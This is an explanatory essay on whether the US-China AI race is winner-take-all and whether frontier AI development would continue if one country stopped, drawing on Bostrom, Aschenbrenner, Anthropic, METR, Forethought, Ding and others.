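# Is the AI race winner-take-all, and would AI development continue if one country stopped?

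## The two claims and what each would have to show

States now compete over artificial intelligence (AI), above all the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Officials in Washington often call the competition over frontier AI a race, and two claims about that race shape much of the argument over how fast AI should advance.

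The winner-take-all claim is that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain lasting power over all the others. The continuation claim is that AI development will go on whatever any single country decides, because other governments will support it with their own money and under their own laws.

American politicians made both claims within a few days in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump, asked about a slowdown the next day, said "whoever wins AI wins". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium, meaning a halt to AI development, was impossible without losing the edge to China.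 *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, relayed his remark from Reuters. The two claims need separate evidence because Trump was talking about what the winner gets, while Johnson was talking about what a rival would do if the United States stopped.

### What winner-take-all would require

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the winner-take-all view the dominance doctrine and sets out its steps. First, AI systems come to do most or all of the research that improves AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the building of their more capable successors, human researchers no longer limit the pace, and a small lead grows. The leading country then uses its better AI to develop weapons, defences and industry that no rival can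 match. Finally, it uses that superiority, by threat or by force, to stop everyone else's AI programmes. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep doing so. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Every step has to hold. A lead that grows but yields no usable weapon is only a commercial success. If rivals soon copy a superior weapon, its owner gets a short monopoly, roughly like the four years the United States had with the atomic bomb. Adherents also assume that the builders of such a system can control it. Amadori and colleagues distinguish them on this point from a second camp, which expects about the same pace of progress but thinks humanity would lose control of the result, in which case it would hardly matter which country came first.

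Much of what politicians say about winning is weaker than the winner-take-all claim. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". A country could reap all those benefits and still face rivals with good AI of their own. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, quote the passage in order to dispute it in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They think an American lead is worth having but deny that it differs in kind from a lead in any other globally competitive industry.

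### What continuation would require

The continuation claim holds if at least one other country has the means to build frontier AI without help from the country that stopped, and its government still wants to. A government shows this through state backing, which can be money, purchases, land, energy, permits or favourable law. Since private companies pay for most frontier work in the United States, a defender of the claim also has to show that investors would stay or that governments would replace their money.

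People who argue about stopping AI development often mean different things by it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, one speaker proposes that the United States and China both halt, and the other keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. The reply may well be true, but it does not answer the proposal. The continuation claim is about one country stopping by itself. Whether rivals would accept a joint agreement is a separate question. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China would refuse a deal that put it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

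Slowing down is different from stopping. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while companies continue to deploy AI. One way to do this is to cap the compute that companies use for research. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly advanced chips in data centres, used to train and run models. A country that paces its research still continues frontier research, so evidence that China would carry on after an American halt does not settle what the US would lose by pacing.

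The word "continue" is also somewhat vague. If the leader stopped, the followers might keep improving at the same speed, improve more slowly, or only keep using the models they already had. Followers that improved slowly would still overtake a leader that had stopped, but there would be more time to negotiate.

### How the two claims bear on each other

Both claims depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries and its adoption across an economy. One measure of the spread between countries is the catch-up lag, the time a following country needs to match what the leading country's models could already do. A short lag weakens the winner-take-all claim because it makes it harder for any country to win outright. It also strengthens the continuation claim, since more countries could carry on if one dropped out. Open-weight models speed up diffusion because their developers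 publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough compute can run or adapt and nobody can recall.

The lag matters even to people who expect no outright winner. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei reasoned that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe, whereas evenly matched countries would not have that time.

But followers who learn mainly by copying need someone to copy. Arbel and Tokson argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. If they are right, an American halt would slow China too. Rapid spread would then support the continuation claim only to the extent that Chinese developers can advance without copying.

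A government that believes the winner takes all has a very strong reason not to stop, so wide acceptance of the winner-take-all claim makes continued development more likely, whether or not anyone could win. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how officials and online publics in the United States and China discussed a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They describe a loop in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and export controls (laws that forbid or license the sale of listed goods to certain countries) as proof that the race is real.

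A person can hold both claims, either one, or neither. Trump holds both, at least by implication, since his worry about giving up the lead makes sense only if China would continue. Those in the dominance camp who expect the winner to shut down all other programmes accept winner-take-all but ultimately reject continuation, because one country's decision would then end development everywhere else. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, leans towards continuation alone. In a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang doubts that there would be a decisive strategic advantage and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Arbel and Tokson come closest to holding neither, since they see no finish line and think that measured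 pacing and international agreements become possible once governments stop thinking of AI development as a race.

### What a national programme needs

To continue AI development alone, a country would need chips, electricity, capital, skilled people, data and legal permission. Few countries have all of these, and a handful of companies control some of them.

Chips are the scarcest input. The American company Nvidia designs roughly 90% of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI worldwide, according to Hajdari (2026), *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay, *The AI Balance of Power*. In October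 2026, Parrack put the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one.

Electricity is a local and often political issue. Superville and Tang report that many American communities are trying to block data centres, amid complaints about farmland, water and rising bills. Wang advises the United States to build more power capacity, because China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

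The capital is mostly private and mostly American. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that by March 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal. Private investors can also withdraw their money. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) raises the possibility that a market correction would shift attention from expensive frontier models to open-source ones that are cheaper to deploy.

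Skilled people are spread more evenly. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Data is harder to count by country. Developers collect text, code and images, and they can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it gives a follower some benefit from the leader's work.

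Legal permission covers the right to train on that data, to build and connect data centres, and to release the finished model. Every government can grant or withhold this permission at home, which is not true of chips. China requires models to pass safety and content reviews before release, as Hajdari notes. In August 2026 the White House was reviewing a framework, voluntary at that point, for vetting frontier models before release, according to CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?*.

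Together, these needs rule out most countries. The Austrian institute oiip, in *The Great AI Game*, finds near monopolies at each layer of the supply chain and concludes that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends. If so, the continuation claim at the frontier depends on whether China would carry on without the United States, or the United States without China. Other governments are still paying for sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity under their own country's control, and they may not need the whole supply chain if they aim below the frontier.

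### Three contests called "the race"

People use "the AI race" for at least three contests, and a country's position can differ in each.

One contest is to build the most capable model. The United States leads, with China some months behind. American companies often describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most cognitive tasks.

Another contest is to put AI to use across an economy. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a tool rather than to reach AGI. Asia Times similarly describes America as building AI and China as deploying it.

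The third is military. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* quotes the view that once models are good enough, a three-month gap in quality can disappear quickly if the other side is better at working AI into its operations. A country without a frontier model can do well at this. CEPA calls Ukraine the world's fastest adopter of battlefield AI and reports that its AI-enabled drones have raised strike success from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

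China shows that a country can be behind in one of the first two contests and ahead in the other. Its developers have less compute than their American rivals, and their best models are less capable. Yet most of their leading models are free to download, and Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brookings also says China has a sizable advantage in robots, vehicles and other physical uses of AI, because Chinese firms can manufacture the hardware cheaply and at scale. American and Chinese officials can therefore both say accurately that their country is ahead, if the Americans mean the best model and the Chinese mean factories and downloads.

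The two claims do not apply equally to all three contests. The winner-take-all argument is about how having the most capable model could lead to military power, and it has little to do with how many factories use AI. If one country stopped developing AI, adoption would almost certainly continue because open-weight models are already on computers around the world, so the dispute is about whether frontier development would continue.

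### Where the positions part

People who disagree about the two claims tend to disagree on these questions:

1. Does a lead in AI feed on itself, or does the knowledge behind it reach rivals faster than the leader can pull away?
2. If one country stopped, would the others carry on, or would some of them find it in their own interest to stop or slow down too?
3. How long is the catch-up lag, and is it growing?
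4. Could a country turn a lead of that size into lasting power over rivals that have nuclear weapons and large industries?
5. How firmly do public money and law hold up AI programmes in the United States, in China and elsewhere, and would they be enough if private investors withdrew?
6. When one country restricted a technology in the past, did the work end, slow down or move abroad?

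## The case that the first country to powerful AI wins everything

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that whether a project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far it is ahead of the second-best project when its AI becomes superintelligent.

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's chapter on this question for an online reading group. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thinks a lead that small could be enough with AI because progress may speed up sharply during the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A second project might start its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

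Bostrom treats an AI's rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, describes what he calls the crossover, when much of that effort starts to come from the AI itself and recursive self-improvement begins. He also expects improvement to get easier during the takeoff, and concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely, though he does not rule out a slow one.

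Bostrom was writing about projects, which could be companies or even small teams. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the summary, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. A large country needs a much smaller jump, since it already has an army and a sizeable share of the world's output. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. So the claim is easier to defend for countries than for companies.

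### Why months might be enough

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later.

In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large an advantage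 as the coalition's lead of two or three decades.

His claim about months also assumes that AI improves itself very quickly once it can do AI research. If so, a country with a lead of a few months could have substantially superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. The leader might not even need to build new weapons, because superhuman hacking alone could perhaps disable its rival's forces.

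The Gulf War is good evidence that a decades-long lead in deployed weapons can be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the coalition had spent those decades manufacturing the weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would shorten that stage too.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a more cautious case. In its first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation by Chinese companies. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. American AI underpins the world economy, and democracies set the rules for its use.

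In the second scenario, the United States leaves the gaps open, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces, which more than makes up for its slightly weaker models. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI from their data centres to much of the world, especially poorer countries.

Anthropic does not hold the strict winner-take-all claim. It describes an ongoing contest for advantage and writes that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line. In its second scenario, the country with the best model loses ground to one that uses its models better, which could not happen if the strict claim were true. But like Bostrom and Aschenbrenner, Anthropic believes that being ahead can help a country get further ahead. It argues that a country with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this will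 matter more as models do more of the research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson asks three questions about this feedback loop: how much research labour a better model supplies, how much that labour adds to the total research effort, and how much better the next model is as a result. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough. If extra AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, their labour adds little to the total research effort and the acceleration fades.

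METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Davidson thinks a speed-up that large refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because labour alone produced it. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but he considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely, because a shortage of compute could still slow progress later.

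Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Models also still do some parts of research badly. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

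A compute shortage would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would not necessarily weaken the winner-take-all case. It would also favour whichever country had more chips, and that country could then pull away slowly. The United States has several times as many chips as China.

### What a six-month lead amounts to

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. A country six months ahead on this measure is about 1.7 doublings ahead (6 ÷ 3.6), so its models can handle tasks roughly 3.2 times as long (2^1.7). If both countries' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio will still be 3.2 after ten years.

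If capability doubled every month, the same six months would be six doublings, a ratio of 64. But the ratio also depends on when each side speeds up. The table starts from a ratio of 3.2 and shows where the two countries would be a year later.

| What happens | Ratio after a year | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep doubling every 3.6 months | 3.2 | 6 months |
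| Both switch to monthly doubling on the same day | 3.2 | about 7 weeks |
| Each switches to monthly doubling on reaching the leader's starting level | 64 | 6 months |
| The leader doubles every 3.6 months, the follower every 7.2 | 10 | 24 months |

The ratio between the leader and the follower widens only if the leader speeds up before the follower does, or if the follower grows more slowly throughout. If both gain access to the same AI researchers at the same time, for example because someone steals or publishes the model, faster growth shortens the lead in months but leaves the ratio unchanged.

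Kokotajlo made a mistake of this kind and then corrected it. He had argued that a lead of between four months and three years could give one project a decisive strategic advantage even if AI advanced gradually, and that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. He later realised that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. If every project keeps its discoveries secret, the projects are like identical cars accelerating up a ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind behind both cars. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded, nearly reversing his original argument, that gradual, widely shared progress makes a decisive strategic advantage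 less likely.

Models that handle tasks 64 times as long on METR's scale do not make an army 64 times as strong, either. The winner-take-all view relies on weapons and economic growth to turn a lead in AI into a lead in power.

### Weapons and cyber operations

A lead in AI could matter soonest in hacking, because software needs no factory. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The same skill helps defenders. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A country with a few months' head start can therefore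 attack its rival's unpatched systems or patch its own before the rival can attack.

Physical weapons take longer because new kinds of drones, sensors and interceptors have to be designed, tested and manufactured in quantity. Anthropic says a government can field a new AI capability in targeting or drone swarms within weeks, which seems plausible if the drones already exist and only need new software. For new hardware, a six-month lead gives little advantage unless AI also speeds up manufacturing, so Aschenbrenner's scenario also includes automated factories that make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

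The most demanding part of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns nuclear weapons. A country that can still retaliate with them has not lost, however far behind it is in other ways. He thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's deterrent pre-emptively. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its forces, and missile defences would stop any missiles it still launched. All of this would have to work almost perfectly the first time, before the rival felt threatened enough to strike.

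### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explores this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay it calls speculative.

Today's economies grow roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, as in the first row of the table. But once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn output directly into more AI and robot workers, which produce more output to build still more workers. The growth rate may then rise as the economy gets bigger. Forethought models this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly output feeds back into growth.

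Suppose one economy starts at twice the size of another. Under this formula, when the larger economy has doubled, it is three times the size of the smaller, and when it has grown tenfold, it is 11 times the size. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits set in.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. The leading country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose severalfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

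Forethought finds one objection most convincing, which is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Most of the new robots would then come from factories outside the United States. To prevent this, the government would have to block sales that made the country richer, and Forethought doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do it. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks will largely stop once AI systems do the research, because no human will know the secrets or be able to steal them. The reader argues that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, maybe months, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reply is reasonable for research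 secrets, but it does not cover robots and chips, which a foreign buyer can take apart.

Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much, as Forethought acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

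An economic lead could still be temporary, since followers would catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. Forethought suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Space offers far more energy than the Earth does, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

### What the view recommends

Export controls are meant to slow the follower's growth, as in the last row of the table. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and more money to enforce them. It also wants to close a gap in the law, which covers the sale of American chips but does not stop Chinese companies from using them remotely in data centres abroad. Anthropic expects these measures, together with curbs on distillation, to extend a lead of several months to a year or two.

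Security against theft keeps the follower from speeding up at the same time as the leader. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily break into American AI companies. He feared it would steal the key algorithms, which he thought someone could explain in an hour's phone call, and use them to train a comparable model. He thought the theft of an automated AI researcher would be worse, because China could immediately begin its own intelligence explosion. Anthropic worries more about distillation, which it wants Congress to declare illegal.

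The third recommendation, building faster, lets the leader speed up sooner. Aschenbrenner expected the largest future data centres to need about 100 gigawatts of power. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so he thought it might outbuild the Americans.

Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that the United States can spend part of it on safety. He has little hope for a treaty while the race is close, because a country that broke it in secret might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. But he recognises that if China believed the same argument, it would have a strong incentive to sabotage American data centres before that point.

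Some of the advice conflicts. Anthropic wants the United States to promote American AI around the world, partly to deny Chinese companies those markets. Forethought's analysis suggests that a country trying to outgrow the others should do nearly the opposite and restrict what it sells abroad. Selling only to allies would reduce the conflict, but then the allied bloc would pull ahead, rather than the United States alone.

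### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic sells frontier models and competes with Chinese developers. Every measure it recommends would help its business. Chip controls hold back rival developers, a ban on distillation protects its products from imitation, and export promotion enlarges its market. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The scenarios paper came out in May during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, and investors in an AI company have reason to welcome the idea that an early lead lasts.

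Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, and course material from Aalborg University later put the fund at over $1.5 billion. These financial interests are a good reason to check the parts of the argument that rest on a company's own evidence, but they don't make the argument wrong. Bostrom made the core of it before a frontier AI industry existed to profit from it.

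### Which premises evidence could settle

The first premise to test is that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. If so, doubling times should keep getting shorter, including on tasks that are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Researchers could also test the premise by measuring how much progress extra AI labour produces when compute stays fixed.

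The view also assumes that the follower does not speed up at the same time. The obvious way to check is to measure how many months the follower takes to catch up, though a steady lag is compatible with either side of the argument. If progress is accelerating, a lag that stays at six months means the leader's advantage in capability is growing, but the advantage may not be growing if the lag is shrinking.

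The leading government would also have to protect its lead consistently for years, even when that cost its companies sales. Early evidence is unfavourable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* scores his 2024 forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response he expected.

The economic case for winner-take-all depends on how fast automated factories can build more automated factories. Forethought estimates that the stock of machines and buildings would double about once a year after AGI. As robots improve, engineers will be able to compare that estimate with real production lines.

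The military premise is the hardest to test. Exercises can show whether AI finds more submarines or gets through stronger defences, but not whether a first strike would destroy every weapon a rival could use to retaliate. Nor can anyone yet test whether a government could control a superintelligent system well enough to use it for such a strike.

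## The case that AI spreads and no country keeps it

Some people expect AI to be as important as electricity but doubt that any country will keep it to itself. They think rivals learn to build a new kind of model within months, while factories, hospitals and armies take years to reorganise around it. If both are true, the leading country loses its head start before it can do much with the model.

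### Ding on why the widest user gains most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which focuses on general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity, have so many uses that they eventually change most of an economy. To explain the rise of great powers, Ding asks which country spread such a technology throughout its economy fastest, and what enabled it to do so. Earlier scholars tended to ask which country produced the most inventions in the newest industries.

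One of Ding's cases is the United States in the decades before 1914, when it overtook Britain as the leading economy even though Germany was stronger in the newest industries. German companies dominated the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and ambitious American scientists often went to Europe to study. The American advantage was in machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American gunmakers had developed this method in the first half of the nineteenth century. Makers of sewing machines adopted it, then makers of bicycles and eventually cars, so an improvement in one industry soon helped the others.

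Ding attributes this to skills. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, many of them in the land-grant colleges that Congress began funding in 1862, and the profession agreed on common standards for parts such as screws. Little of this was secret, and British and German firms bought American machine tools, but they had fewer people who could reorganise a factory around them.

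The American rise took decades, far longer than any plausible lead in AI models. The United States then led the world economy for generations, so adopting a technology widely can itself bring a lasting lead. Ding's history is evidence against the idea that the lead goes to whoever invents first, but it doesn't show that nobody wins.

Ding also argues that the United States is better than China at diffusing key technologies, according to an interview in The Wire China. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his finding that China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest. He reached this view before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads, though downloads show only that people can get a model, not that companies have reorganised around it.

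### Why adoption is slower than invention

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products (innovation) and the spread of those products (diffusion), and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law: a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

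On that timescale a short lead hardly matters. If an economy needs 20 years to reorganise around AI, a country whose models arrive six months late loses 2.5% of that time. It could make up the delay by training people faster or building power stations sooner.

Models improved quickly over the next year and a half, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not deny it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they had already warned that anyone drawn to their thesis by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. The thesis is about how fast society changes, so better models do not refute it. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception because recursive self-improvement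 is the first step in the winner-take-all argument.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will still set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, since an agent that can't complete a research project alone can still make human researchers much faster.

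Slow adoption across an economy offers less protection against a single laboratory or intelligence agency. A government that wants to break into a rival's power grid needs a good model and a small team, and it doesn't have to wait for law firms and hospitals to adopt AI.

But armed forces can also be slow to adopt new models. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work. He cites reports that it planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. A six-month national lead is of little use to a military that is 20 months behind its own country's companies. In a crisis, though, a government would probably skip much of the certification.

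### One level ahead or fifteen

By the time one country has a superintelligence that could defeat today's armies, its main rival will have much better AI than it has today. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) turns this point into an argument about capability levels, numbered CL-1, CL-2 and so on.

The two philosophers write that supporters of racing seem to imagine some level, CL-N, at which AI lets its owner dominate everyone with weaker AI, even a rival at CL-(N−1). They see no reason to assume that such a level exists. A country at CL-30 might well dominate one at CL-15 without any single step between those levels being decisive. The leader would then have to be many levels ahead to dominate. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is consistent with this, since the coalition's weapons were decades ahead of Iraq's.

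Whether the argument still holds if growth is faster depends on how many levels ahead the leader is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not define a level, so suppose it is one doubling of METR's time horizon, which takes about 3.6 months at the current pace. Suppose also the follower passes through the same levels at the same speed, but later.

| Time per level | Levels in a six-month lead | Lead needed to be 15 levels ahead |
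|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (current pace) | 1.7 | 54 months |
| 1.8 months | 3.3 | 27 months |
| 1 month | 6 | 15 months |
| 12 days | 15 | 6 months |

The argument holds comfortably at the current pace of AI progress, and it would probably hold if the pace doubled. A six-month lead would be worth 15 levels only if AI improved about nine times as fast as it does now. The follower would also have to miss out on the speed-up until it reached the same level by itself.

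Dean Ball predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. A hundredfold increase in research labour could perhaps speed up progress ninefold, unless a shortage of chips held it back.

Fifteen levels is only an example, and the real number probably depends on the task. Destroying a nuclear deterrent might take more than 15, while breaking into a poorly defended network might take one.

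Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the prospect of an intelligence explosion differently. They argue that a country has a decisive strategic advantage only while someone in it controls the AI, and that very fast, careless development makes loss of control more likely. This is a good reason to fear an intelligence explosion, but the argument about levels would still fail if the leader kept control, because its rival would be just as far behind.

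Theft and sabotage are a better answer. The two philosophers expect a country falling behind to try both. They cite a five-level security scale whose top level is enough to stop high-priority operations by the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to four. Faster growth makes theft more attractive, because one stolen model could lift a rival over all 15 levels at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and people who could improve it.

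### What could make a lead last

American politicians and companies often argue that light regulation now will secure a lasting lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the durable lead assumption. Its supporters give three reasons a lead might last: followers can't afford the data centres, export controls deny them the chips, and customers find it hard to switch from a model they have built into their products.

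Abiri replies that the United States already had such advantages and Chinese developers caught up anyway. America had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Yet by early 2025 the best Chinese models scored almost as well as the best American ones on several standard tests.

He thinks falling costs are the main reason. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Researchers also publish their methods and change employers, taking their know-how with them.

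But cheaper training mostly helps followers reach a level the leader has already passed. The leader's training gets cheaper too, and a country with ten times the compute can put its savings into a more capable model. Some tests also make the gap look smaller than it is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models were close to the maximum score, so there was little room for a gap. Abiri himself accepts that even one year of superiority could be worth having if it brought decisive security benefits.

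Arbel and Tokson give a more telling example of how knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. A company can't sell a new capability without revealing that it is possible. It would reveal less by keeping its best model for internal research, which is also where recursive self-improvement would happen.

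The two law professors acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines use. Those leads rest on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They argue that AI advances instead spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. But frontier AI depends on chips that TSMC makes with those same ASML machines. The case for rapid spread is therefore strong if ideas are the bottleneck but much weaker if chips are, because the ideas behind a new model may spread across the Pacific in four months while the ability to make the best chips could take decades to follow.

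They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would create a durable lead. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and they expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems start to improve themselves. This argument holds if self-improvement slows down, because the leader would slow down first, but if it continued at a steady exponential rate, the lag would stay the same.

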